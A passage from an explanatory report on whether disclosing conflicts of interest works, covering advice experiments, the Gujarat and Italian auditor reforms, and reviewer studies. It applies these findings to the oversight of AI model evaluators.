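Most conflicted advisers recommended die B. Of the choosers who received that recommendation, 53 per cent followed it when they did not know about the conflict (the researchers' later summaries give 52), and 81 per cent did when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure also increased the share choosing die B when advisers who recommended die A were included, from 42 to 76 per cent of all choosers with a conflicted adviser.

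In a questionnaire afterwards, choosers who had received a disclosure were less likely to think that the adviser had put their interests first. They were also less pleased with their choice and more uncomfortable about turning the adviser down. They liked their advisers slightly less and did not rate them as more honest, so they had not followed the advice out of warmth towards an honest person.

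Disclosing a conflict of interest rightly lowers people's trust in an adviser, but it can also make them more likely to follow the advice. An adviser who says "I gain if you choose B" can sound like someone asking a favour, and people find it hard to refuse a favour face to face. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the way people give to a beggar they would have crossed the road to avoid.

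A second source of pressure is insinuation anxiety, a reluctance to reject advice because doing so would suggest that the adviser is biased. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a patient who declines to join a drug trial. The doctor would ordinarily attribute this to caution or satisfaction with the current drug. But if the doctor has just disclosed a payment from the manufacturer, the refusal looks like an accusation of bias.

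*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports a test of this on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A well-dressed man offered more than 250 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. He then let them swap the $5 for a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, and less than $5 on average. Eight per cent took the lottery when he made no recommendation, and 20 per cent did when he recommended it. When he also said he would get a bonus if they agreed, 42 per cent took it, although they trusted him less. Passengers said they had not wanted to imply he was biased or to deprive him of his bonus.

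The same paper found insinuation anxiety in three experiments with imagined medical consultations, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and whether the conflict was large or small. This matters for rules that exempt small interests from recusal but still require people to declare them. A committee learns almost nothing about the likely bias from the declaration of a trivial shareholding, yet the declaration could still make its members more reluctant to disagree with the shareholder.

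The fall in trust also does harm when the advice is good. Loewenstein and colleagues report that in one of the medical experiments, people who heard the doctor disclose a financial interest were less inclined to consult that doctor again, although nothing showed that the advice was bad. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) examines this damage to the relationship when the advice is good. An official who becomes wary of a well-informed adviser may stop asking for useful advice.

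### What reduces the pressure

Sah and colleagues varied the dice experiment to find out what caused the pressure. The table gives the share of choosers who followed a recommendation to take the worse die.

| Experiment | Condition | Followed the bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original prizes | No disclosure | 53% |
| | Adviser discloses | 81% |
| Larger prizes | No disclosure | 36% |
| | Adviser discloses | 82% |
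| Source of the disclosure | Third party discloses | 52% |
| | Adviser discloses | 84% |
| What the adviser knows | Third party discloses, adviser unaware | 47% |
| | Third party discloses, adviser aware | 72% |
| | Adviser discloses | 92% |
| Choice in front of the adviser, then alone | No disclosure | 28%, then 28% |
| | Adviser discloses | 88%, then 50% |
| Choice made alone from the start | No disclosure | 15% |
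| | Adviser discloses | 59% |

When the top prize rose to $50, fewer people took the worse die without disclosure, presumably because it now cost them more, but with disclosure almost as many took it as before. Even these stakes are tiny compared with those of a decision about an AI model. But choosers who gave in lost their own money, while an official who gives in to a company passes most of the harm on to the public, which may make giving in easier.

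The source of the disclosure made a large difference. When a note from the experimenters revealed the conflict, and the chooser had instructions not to mention it, compliance fell from 84 to 52 per cent. Trust was about the same in both groups, so the third party warned choosers without pressuring them. But choosers who had no warning in the first experiment complied at almost exactly the same rate, 52 per cent. The comparison is rough because the prizes differed slightly between the two experiments, but it suggests that the note removed the harm of disclosure without protecting choosers much.

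Third-party disclosure also worked best when the adviser did not know about it. When choosers learned that the adviser knew they had been warned, compliance with the advice rose from 47 to 72 per cent. People apparently worry less about rejecting advice when the adviser cannot infer anything from the rejection.

Privacy also helped. When choosers could change their choice after the adviser had left, 43 per cent of those who had followed advice given with a disclosed conflict of interest switched to the better die. No one in the group without disclosure switched. But privacy did not solve the problem, because people who chose alone from the beginning still took the worse die far more often with disclosure (59 per cent) than without it (15 per cent). They knew that the adviser would learn their choice some days later, when a voucher did or did not arrive.

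The dice experiments are less informative about whether disclosure corrupts advisers. In the first, 88 per cent of conflicted advisers recommended die B, the worse one, with disclosure and 77 per cent without, a difference that could be chance. In the experiment with private choices, 64 per cent recommended it with disclosure and 76 per cent without. Advisers had little room to exaggerate, because they could only choose between two dice and most already recommended the worse one without disclosure. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who must give a model a pass or a fail has less room to exaggerate than one who estimates the risk as a number.

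One result does fit moral licensing. Advisers whose chooser had taken die B could then privately pick either die for themselves. Only 33 per cent picked the better die without disclosure, compared with 62 per cent with it. Without disclosure, the advisers who passed up the better die seemed to want to believe their own advice. In the experiment with larger prizes, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

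### When a conflict looks like expertise

Disclosure may also make a listener trust the adviser more. In a 2016 study, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel analysed more than 250 recorded consultations in which surgeons at four US veterans' hospitals told men they had early prostate cancer. Surgery and radiation give similar results for this disease, and specialists tend to favour the treatment they provide. Some of the surgeons disclosed this bias, with remarks such as "I'm a surgeon, so I'm biased toward surgery". Six months later, 71 per cent of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26 per cent of patients whose surgeons had not disclosed it.

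The two groups of patients had not differed significantly in their preferences beforehand. But the surgeons chose whether to mention their bias, and those who did may have differed in other ways, for instance by recommending surgery more forcefully. The researchers therefore ran a randomised experiment in which about 450 men of similar age watched a video of an actor playing the surgeon. Among those who heard the surgeon admit a bias, 74 per cent chose surgery, compared with 65 per cent of those who did not.

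The gap was 9 percentage points in the randomised experiment, compared with 45 in the hospitals. The true effect could be larger than 9 points, because the men in the experiment watched a video rather than consulting a surgeon about their own cancer, but most of the hospital gap may have had other causes. The men felt no special pressure to agree. They chose as they did because they thought the surgeon who admitted the bias had more expertise.

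Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found something similar with a financial interest. They showed young adults a real blogger's post praising a flat-hunting website. Some versions added, in large bold type, that the website had paid for the review. Readers of those versions were more willing to click through to the website and follow the blogger's advice, and they thought the blogger was more expert. Fewer than half could recall the disclosure afterwards. When the researchers made readers write down their thoughts about the disclosure, the post became less persuasive, but it was often still at least as persuasive as the version without one.

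These results seem to contradict the dice experiments, in which disclosure reduced trust. They probably differ because choosers in the dice experiments had little else to think about, while the patients and blog readers had much other information and took in the disclosure only in passing. A safety report on an AI model is closer to the blog in this respect. It might run to hundreds of pages, with one line disclosing that the evaluator has advised the developer for three years, which a hurried reader could easily take as a credential.

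Such a reader would be partly right, since insiders often do know more. The mistake is to credit the adviser with more knowledge without also allowing for the adviser's bias.

### Public filings and private meetings

These mechanisms need different conditions, so the same disclosure could be harmless in a public register and harmful across a table.

Moral licensing can occur even when the adviser and the audience never meet. The students in the coin-jar experiment were anonymous and the experimenter carried their forms, yet advisers still exaggerated more when their conflicts were disclosed. Licensing seems to require only that the adviser believes the audience has been warned. A company executive could believe this because of a declaration that nobody has read, and the public would then get worse advice without benefiting from the warning.

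Advisers can exaggerate strategically only if they are giving advice and expect readers to take it less seriously. New York's ownership statements contain no advice and go to the state separately from the developer's safety reports, so they create little opportunity for exaggeration. Illinois audit reports will disclose the auditors' conflicts alongside their findings, which gives an auditor who expects sceptical readers more reason to overstate the findings.

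The panhandler effect and insinuation anxiety depend much more on personal contact. A journalist who reads a filing and then criticises the company doesn't have to disappoint anyone face to face. An official who hears a company's scientist mention a shareholding, and must respond immediately, is much closer to the position of the chooser beside the truck. So is a board member whose chief executive declares an interest in a supplier and stays for the vote.

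Publishing the conflict in advance would help only partly if the two sides go on to meet. In the dice experiments, choosers who knew about the conflict were least likely to follow the advice when the adviser did not know they knew. Disclosure rules can rarely recreate that condition, because the people with the conflicts fill in the forms themselves. The closer comparison is the group in which a third party disclosed the conflict and the adviser knew about the disclosure, where 72 per cent still took the bad advice.

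Regulators may feel this pressure more or less than passers-by do. They may feel it less because refusing companies is part of their job, and Cain suggests that experienced recipients, including managers in government agencies, may know how much to discount the advice they get. They may feel it more because they deal with the same few companies for years and may depend on them for information, so an implied accusation could hurt them more than it would hurt a stranger on a ferry. The experiments show that the pressure exists, but none of them tested a regulator, so they don't show how strong it would be in a government office.

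The remedies from the dice experiments are easy enough to try anyway. An ethics officer, rather than the adviser, could tell a committee about a conflict before the meeting. The committee could decide after the adviser has left and keep individual votes secret. Cain and Banker add that people reject conflicted advice more readily when they have an excuse other than distrust. A rule that every conflicted assessment goes to a second assessor would give officials that excuse, because they could ask for another opinion without implying anything about the first.

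A second opinion can also help people discount conflicted advice. In the last of the 2011 studies, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when they also had unconflicted advice. Loewenstein and colleagues report that, on closer analysis, this worked only if both pieces of advice arrived together, each came with a statement of whether its source had a conflict, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A regulator could arrange the timing and the statements, but clear bias is harder to count on, because two competent assessors can disagree about an AI model without either being biased.

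## The case for removing conflicts instead of revealing them

Second opinions and secret votes may make biased advice easier to reject, but the adviser still gains from giving it. Critics of disclosure therefore want institutions to remove conflicts of interest wherever they can and rely on disclosure only for those that remain.

The basic objection to disclosure is that it leaves the incentive in place. An evaluator who declares a fee from a developer still wants the next contract. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of the credit-rating agencies that assessed mortgage bonds before the financial crisis. The bonds' issuers could hire and fire the agencies. Investors could easily find out who paid for the ratings, but many relied on them anyway. The accounting firms that audited Enron and WorldCom also sold them consulting services, and an unfavourable audit could have cost them that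 work. After those scandals, US regulators went beyond disclosure and made accounting firms separate the two businesses, though companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Disclosure also shifts responsibility for dealing with a conflict from the institution that tolerates it to the recipient, who usually knows less. If a hospital makes its doctors disclose payments from drug companies instead of banning them, each patient has to work out what the payments mean. Loewenstein and colleagues see the same problem with nutrition labels, which leave shoppers to improve their own diets, whereas taxing unhealthy food or making healthy meals more convenient changes the options shoppers face. They still support disclosure because people deserve accurate information, but they warn against letting it replace the harder work of eliminating conflicts.

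Sah has since argued that disclosure makes institutions complacent because they feel they have already met their obligations, which would be a kind of moral licensing by whole organisations. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate, since nobody can observe what an institution would have done without the option to disclose. Illinois lawmakers, at least, combined disclosure with a ban in their new audit law.

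Research has done little to settle which remedies work best. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of any policy meant to limit the influence of drug and device companies on medical research. It screened 6,385 articles published between 2009 and August 2023 and found 81 that qualified. Almost all dealt with disclosure, and much of the literature uses "conflict of interest policy" and "disclosure policy" interchangeably.

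Of the 81 papers, 34 surveyed whether journals or institutions had a policy. In the median survey, 87 per cent of journals had one for authors, but only about a third had one for editors or peer reviewers, who decide what gets published. Compliance was also poor. In the median study of journal articles, only a third carried the required disclosures. When researchers checked authors' declarations against public records of company payments, the median rate of complete agreement was 37 per cent. Nine of the 81 papers had no statement on whether their own authors had conflicts.

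Graham and colleagues conclude that disclosure is not particularly effective at reducing bias, and they ask researchers to test other remedies instead of surveying disclosure policies. Their review does not show that other remedies work better, because hardly anyone has tested them in medical research. It also leaves out medical education, where a widely cited scorecard recommends that schools prohibit some ties to industry. Studies of bias rarely distinguish a small consulting fee from a large one, so there is little evidence for where to set the limit in a rule that bans interests above a certain amount.

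### How the stronger remedies work and what they cost

Recusal works for narrow conflicts. A board member who part-owns a supplier can leave the room while the others vote on its contract, and the company loses little if the others know the subject equally well. But a chief executive with a large shareholding has an interest in almost everything the company decides, so full recusal would leave them almost no part in running it.

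Recusal also depends on somebody noticing the conflict. In interviews that Graham and colleagues reviewed, members of US medical research ethics boards said that many boards relied on members to step aside voluntarily. Federal rules restrict what members with conflicts may do, but do not require them to tell the chair about those conflicts. Voluntary recusal therefore leaves the decision to the member with the conflict, and people are poor judges of their own bias.

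Stepping aside achieves even less when the institution itself has the conflict of interest. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) describes the gene-therapy trial in which a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in 1999. The University of Pennsylvania and the lead scientist both owned part of a company that funded the institute behind the trial. If the scientist had handed the trial to a colleague, the colleague would still have worked for one of the company's owners.

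Divestment ends the interest. The owner bears the cost, which can include tax on the sale and missing out on any later rise in the shares' value. Selling is not always possible. Tech Policy Press points out that assessors recruited from AI companies usually have to wait before they can cash out their shares.

A blind trust is an alternative for people who want to stay invested. They hand their assets to an independent trustee, who buys and sells without telling them what the trust holds. They still know what they put in, so the trust becomes blind only as the trustee replaces the original assets. If the trustee cannot sell a stake in a private AI company, the owner knows the trust still holds it, and the conflict remains.

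Waiting periods address conflicts of interest that come from jobs people hope to get. An evaluator who must wait two years before joining a company they assessed has less to gain from pleasing it, because the job may be gone by then. Waiting periods can also stop former employees from assessing their old company for a time. Either way, people may have to spend months outside the field they know best, and some will turn down the oversight job as a result. Knowledge of AI models also goes out of date quickly, so a long wait before assessing a former employer could leave a person without much of the expertise that made them worth hiring.

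A limit on the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client helps the auditor survive losing that client. An auditor that earns 60 per cent of its income from one developer might not survive giving it a bad report, while one that earns 10 per cent probably would. But with a limit of 15 per cent, an auditor needs at least seven clients, because six could supply at most 90 per cent of its income. So few companies build the most capable AI models that an auditor working only for them might exceed the limit even if they all hired it. A large accounting firm could comply easily but might know less about AI.

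When auditors are paid from a common pool, no single client pays them. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, each leading AI company would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. Joining would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessments could presumably stop paying. Compulsory funding avoids this weakness. Graham and colleagues mention that Italy taxes drug companies to pay for research that benefits the public.

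A pool would achieve little if each company could still choose its own assessor, because the company could pick a lenient one. Someone else therefore has to assign the assessor. The assigned assessor then has to spend time learning about an unfamiliar company, and the company has to share its secrets with people it did not choose.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment there with the state's regulator. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited each audit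 team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Everyone involved knew about the conflict of interest, because the law made plants hire their auditors. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the low prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal check.

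The regulator had discounted the advice almost to nothing, which kept it from being fooled. It still didn't know which plants were breaking the law, because discounting can correct for bias in a report but can't supply measurements that nobody took.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

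1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, typically within about ten days.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

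Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that anyone would check. The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means a reading between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment per audit | about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
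| Engineers' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

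The researchers measured the plants' emissions about six months after the last audits. On average, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than those in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28 per cent reduction. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

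The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator penalised plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

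Because the researchers made the changes together, they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants choose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency win business. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or take a payment on the side. If the fee is too low, auditors cannot afford to measure. The pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses may have mattered. But the bonuses started everywhere in the new system at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

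The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution is about $7,300. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the study, the regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, and the revised scheme of January 2015 cited the findings. Software now assigns auditors across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says that the new rules require random assignment and a second check of auditors' work. These are only part of what the experiment tested, so its results do not show how well the statewide version works.

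Some of these changes would be easier to copy in AI oversight than others. An auditor could earn a bonus when a second laboratory gets the same test results, but nobody can check within ten days whether an evaluator was right to call a model safe enough to release. Central payment and random assignment don't require a known correct answer, so they could be used for such judgments too. The Gujarat auditors seem to have made up many of their numbers, whereas an AI evaluator is more likely to be sincere but biased. The experiment did not test whether the changes would reduce that kind of bias.

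### Changing only who chooses the auditor

Italy has tried random assignment without the repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses used in Gujarat. Every Italian municipality needs an auditor, or a panel of three in larger places, to check its accounts. Local politicians used to choose these auditors, but a 2011 reform gave the task to local offices of the interior ministry, which draw names by computer, in public, from a regional list of qualified accountants. They draw three names for each post, with the second and third as reserves in case the first declines. Municipalities switched over as their old auditors' terms expired, starting in December 2012, so researchers could compare those that switched early with those that switched later.

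The reform broke old ties between auditors and municipalities. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the share of auditors serving a second term in the same place fell from 57 to 1 per cent, the share living in the municipality they audited from 31 to less than 1 per cent, and the share with the same surname as a local politician from 7 to 1 per cent.

The effect on public finances is much less clear. Vannutelli found that municipalities with randomly assigned auditors spent 9 per cent more on repaying debt and increased their net surpluses by 8 per cent, mainly by collecting more of the property tax owed. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell and more municipalities showed signs of financial distress. They concluded that the accounts had become more truthful. In central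 and southern Italy, the figures also came closer to Benford's law, a statistical pattern in the first digits of genuine figures that invented figures often don't follow.

Both papers present their results as support for random assignment, although one found larger surpluses and the other smaller ones. If either result would count as a success, surpluses are a poor test of the reform. Vannutelli excluded self-governing regions because they set their own budget rules, while Barone and colleagues included some in their comparison group, so Vannutelli's comparison is probably cleaner. The safest conclusion is that random assignment makes auditors more independent, but its effect on the accounts is still disputed.

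People who lose the power to choose their auditor may also try to get it back. In December 2019, Italy's large municipalities persuaded the government to let them appoint the heads of their audit panels again. In the United States, according to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform law left this out.

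### Objections to removing conflicts

The shortage of experts is a stronger objection to banning shareholders, which excludes people, than to a pool or a lottery, which only changes who pays and assigns them. Even so, a lottery might send an expert to a company whose technology they don't understand. Vannutelli reports that the Italian reform did more good where auditors had more expertise, and suggests that there may be a "bias-information trade-off", in which a rule that reduces bias can also reduce knowledge. But the reform attracted almost 14,000 new auditors, about 60 per cent of the list. They had never audited a municipality but had as much general accounting experience as the others. Sharing out the work more fairly may therefore attract people whom the old system excluded. A similar reform in AI is unlikely to attract auditors as quickly, because the field has no comparable reserve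 of trained ones.

Companies may also refuse to let in an evaluator they did not choose. In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten plants in the study filed no report in a given year, with little difference between the two systems. An AI company that grants access voluntarily could withhold its model from an assigned evaluator it did not want. Assigning evaluators would probably require a law that makes companies cooperate. Without such a law, an evaluator the company chose might learn more than an independent one it kept out.

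Some conflicts cannot be removed by selling an investment or waiting for time to pass. Dunn, Coiera and colleagues (2016), in *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, observe that every researcher has interests, whether financial, personal or ideological. An evaluator who has argued for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, or that such fears are absurd, has a reputation at stake when judging a new model. Researchers have studied non-financial interests like this less than financial ones. Haarmann and colleagues reviewed 48 publications on the conflicts of hospitals, universities and similar institutions. All but one discussed direct financial gains, while about half discussed non-financial interests such as prestige or career advancement.

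Excluding everyone with strong views would leave few people who knew the subject, but a panel can include people who disagree, so that no single view decides the result. Social ties are easier to avoid. Vannutelli found that the improvements in Italian local finances came from places whose new auditor lived at least an hour's drive away, which suggests that distance from local friends and colleagues helped. But AI safety is a small field where many people know one another, so even choosing evaluators by lottery might often pick a former colleague of someone they would evaluate. Institutions still have good reason to remove the financial conflicts they can, since an evaluator with strong opinions and no shares has one fewer reason to be biased.

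Supporters of disclosure reply that somebody must report a conflict before anyone can remove it. This is true of recusal and divestment, because an ethics officer cannot order an official to sell shares the officer does not know about. The report does not have to be public, but it must reach someone with the power to act on it. A pool or a lottery needs less information, because it changes the arrangement for everyone. The Gujarat system removed the plants' control over auditors' fees without asking auditors to declare those fees. But a lottery could still assign an auditor to a plant their family owned, and the organisers would know to draw another name only if the auditor told them.

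## Do readers, reviewers and regulators find and use disclosures?

Even when people declare their conflicts of interest, readers may not find the declarations or take them into account. The coin-jar and dice experiments tested people with no special knowledge, who had to decide quickly. AI oversight relies mostly on experts reading documents, and they might make better use of disclosures.

### A trial with expert reviewers

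The closest test took place at a leading journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Authors had to declare their conflicts of interest to the editors, but the outside researchers who reviewed submitted manuscripts did not normally see the declarations. Between June 2014 and January 2018, John, Loewenstein and colleagues emailed the declarations to about half of the reviewers (*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, 2019). The trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts.

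Software randomly chose whether a manuscript's first reviewer received the declarations, then alternated for later reviewers, so that reviewers with and without them would judge the same work. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's names, and the editors did not know about the trial. Reviewers rated how desirable it was to publish each manuscript on a scale from 1 to 5. The table covers the 888 manuscripts that received both kinds of review. Its last column gives the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well.

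| Manuscripts | Score without declarations | Score with declarations | Likely range of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (888) | 2.70 | 2.74 | −0.05 to +0.14 |
| Authors declared a conflict (319) | 2.85 | 2.96 | −0.05 to +0.26 |
| Authors declared none (569) | 2.62 | 2.62 | −0.11 to +0.12 |
| Authors declared commercial funding (115) | 2.85 | 2.88 | −0.24 to +0.30 |

If reviewers had discounted conflicted work, they would have given it lower scores. The data are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.05 points, and the journal's editors had said that it would take a difference of about 0.4 to change their decision. The result for commercial funding is less precise, but it is also inconsistent with a fall of 0.4. Reviewers showed no sign of discounting in seven narrower scores either, for qualities such as method and objectivity.

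Most reviewers noticed the declarations but tended to think the conflicts unimportant. In a follow-up survey, 78 per cent of those who had been emailed declarations remembered seeing them. The survey also asked whether the authors had significant conflicts, and the average answer for manuscripts with a declared conflict was 2.11 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The reviewers were also confident that they could correct for a conflict, though they knew they had not done so. Most agreed that they knew what effect the declarations should have on their evaluation, but they were less sure that a typical reviewer would know. When John and colleagues asked what score they would have given in the other group, the average guess was 2.67, almost the same as the average real score of 2.69. Of 221 reviewers asked whether a declaration had affected their written report, 81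 per cent answered "not at all".

The reviewers may have been right not to act on the disclosures. A reviewer can examine a study's methods directly, and many of the declared conflicts were mild. More manuscripts had government funding than commercial funding, and it is hard to tell from a government grant which way a study of emergency care might be biased. As John and colleagues point out, the reviewers also had no instructions on what to do about a conflict, such as whether to check the methods harder or consult another expert.

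These expert reviewers avoided the mistake of the lay listeners who followed advice more often once they knew it was biased, probably because the reviewers never met the authors and learned about the conflicts from the journal. But the disclosure did not help them. An official who reads a developer's safety report without meeting the developer is in much the same position, though the official can be surer which conclusions serve the developer's interest.

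### What experts say they would do

Conflicts of interest seem to matter a great deal to people when researchers ask them directly. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) described research findings to academic economists and a representative sample of Americans, and asked how much they trusted the conclusions. Learning of a conflict cut trust in an economics paper by 30 per cent on average, and by 25 per cent among the most eminent economists.

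| What respondents learned | Fall in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | 37% |
| The author received $1 million | 44% |
| The author is seeking a job with an organisation that benefits from the findings | 42% |
| The author took such a job two years after publishing | 30% |
| The author was an expert witness for a private plaintiff | 28% |
| The author was an expert witness for the US Department of Justice | 15% |
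| A company supplied private data and kept the right to review the results | 52% |

Raising the fee a hundredfold, to a million dollars, lowered trust in the author by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that respondents were thinking of unconscious bias, since a researcher who sold results would presumably distort them more for a million dollars. Trust in the job-seeker fell about as much as trust in the author paid a million dollars. Trust fell the most when a company had the right to review the results. Evaluators who test AI models on terms set by the developer could face the same suspicion.

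The economists were more lenient towards people in their own field. Those who study competition between firms marked down an antitrust expert witness less than financial economists did, while financial economists were more lenient towards a consultant who wrote about a trading strategy. Barrios and colleagues think researchers admit bias less readily in close colleagues than in others. If so, AI safety experts may be the wrong people to judge how much each other's consulting fees matter.

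The 30 per cent figure understates how poorly respondents rate conflicted work, because readers already allow for the chance that any paper has a conflict. Barrios and colleagues found some kind of conflict in 59 per cent of the papers that a top economics journal published in 2022 and 2023. Suppose readers expect that rate, and value an unconflicted paper at 100 and a conflicted one at 49. A paper of unknown status is then worth about 70, the weighted average. Learning of a conflict lowers its value from 70 to 49, a fall of 30 per cent.

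This simplified calculation matches the 2024 paper's conclusion that a conflicted paper is worth less than half as much as an unconflicted one. In a later version, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) put the figure at 61 per cent, so the size of the discount is still very uncertain.

### Why stated and actual discounts differ

The survey and the journal trial measured different things. A reviewer can give two studies the same score for quality and still trust the conclusions less in the one with a conflict of interest. But this cannot explain the whole gap between the two results. In *Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions*, Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues had 749 British doctors each read one shortened review article, on gout or dyspepsia, with one of four statements about the author's interests. Which statement the doctors saw made no significant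 difference to their confidence in the article's conclusions. Only about one in ten of the doctors invited had volunteered, but volunteers would presumably have been more attentive than most.

How noticeable a conflict is probably matters more. A conflict is easier to overlook in a full manuscript, as it was in the blog post, than in a survey's short description of a study. John and colleagues cite an earlier study that showed doctors only one abstract, to make the study's purpose less obvious, and found that the conflict did not affect how credible the doctors found the research. Most studies that showed several abstracts in a row, with different conflicts, did find an effect. Respondents also know that they are supposed to distrust industry money, and saying in a survey that they do has no consequences for them.

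Doctors and scientists seem to discount research slightly in some real decisions when its authors disclose conflicts. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023) studied authors who had to disclose conflicts for the first time because medical journals changed their policies. Other researchers then cited those authors' earlier articles less. The earlier articles had not changed, so their quality probably doesn't explain the drop.

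Leuz and colleagues also looked at which studies experts chose for a database that keeps family doctors up to date. Barrios and colleagues report that disclosure made a study 7 to 16.5 per cent less likely to be included. They think this understates the experts' real doubts, because people hesitate to punish a powerful colleague. They may be right, but a regulator's private doubts protect people only if they affect the decision.

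Disclosure reduced citations but not reviewers' scores, possibly because researchers who distrust one paper can cite another, while a journal reviewer has to judge the manuscript they are given. No study has tested this explanation. An AI regulator may likewise have only one evaluation of a new model.

How much to discount a sponsored result also depends on how much freedom the method leaves the researcher. Barrios and colleagues combined medical studies from 1998 to 2023 and compared the odds of a statistically significant result with and without industry sponsorship. With sponsorship, the odds were 1.3 times as high in randomised trials and 22.4 times as high in observational studies, where researchers have more choices to make about the data. This is another reason to worry more about who paid for an open-ended judgement of an AI model's safety than about who paid for a fixed test of the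 model.

### Finding a declaration

The journal emailed the declarations to its reviewers, but most people have to look for declarations themselves. For *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’* (2023), McCartney, Metsis and colleagues worked with 13 prominent British health professionals to compile a full list of each one's interests from information already online. They then asked members of the public, health workers and students to spend about ten minutes looking for one professional's interests.

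Of the 297 people who agreed to search, 169 reported finding anything. Only 61 found a formal declaration that contained useful information, and five found everything on the list. The marking was generous, and many participants already took an interest in the subject, so the general public would probably do worse. One participant wrote that "patients should not have to do this research". The most useful sources were organised registers, such as the British parliament's. An AI regulator could similarly put evaluators' and advisers' declarations in one searchable place.

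The participants did care about conflicts when they knew about them. Before the search, they read about a doctor recommending an operation. When the doctor mentioned no interests, 95 per cent trusted the doctor at least moderately. The share fell to 54 per cent when the doctor declared a patent and shares in the company that made the implant, and to 22 per cent when the doctor said nothing and the participant later discovered that the company employed the doctor as a consultant.

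Since 2014, the US Open Payments database has published what drug and device companies pay individual doctors. *The Effects of Public Disclosure of Industry Payments to Physicians* (2017) reports an experiment with 278 people in which only 7.9 per cent found their own doctor on a disclosure website. *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that 65 per cent of patients see a doctor who received payments in the previous year. This suggests that many of the searches failed, although some of the doctors who were not found may have had no payments to list.

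Kanter and colleagues surveyed the same 2,180 Americans just before the database opened and again two years later. Three states had already published payments to doctors, so their residents served as a comparison group. The database made people in the other states more likely to know the information existed, but no more likely to know whether their own doctor had taken money. By 2016, 13 per cent of respondents knew they could look up payments, and about 3 per cent knew whether their doctor had received any.

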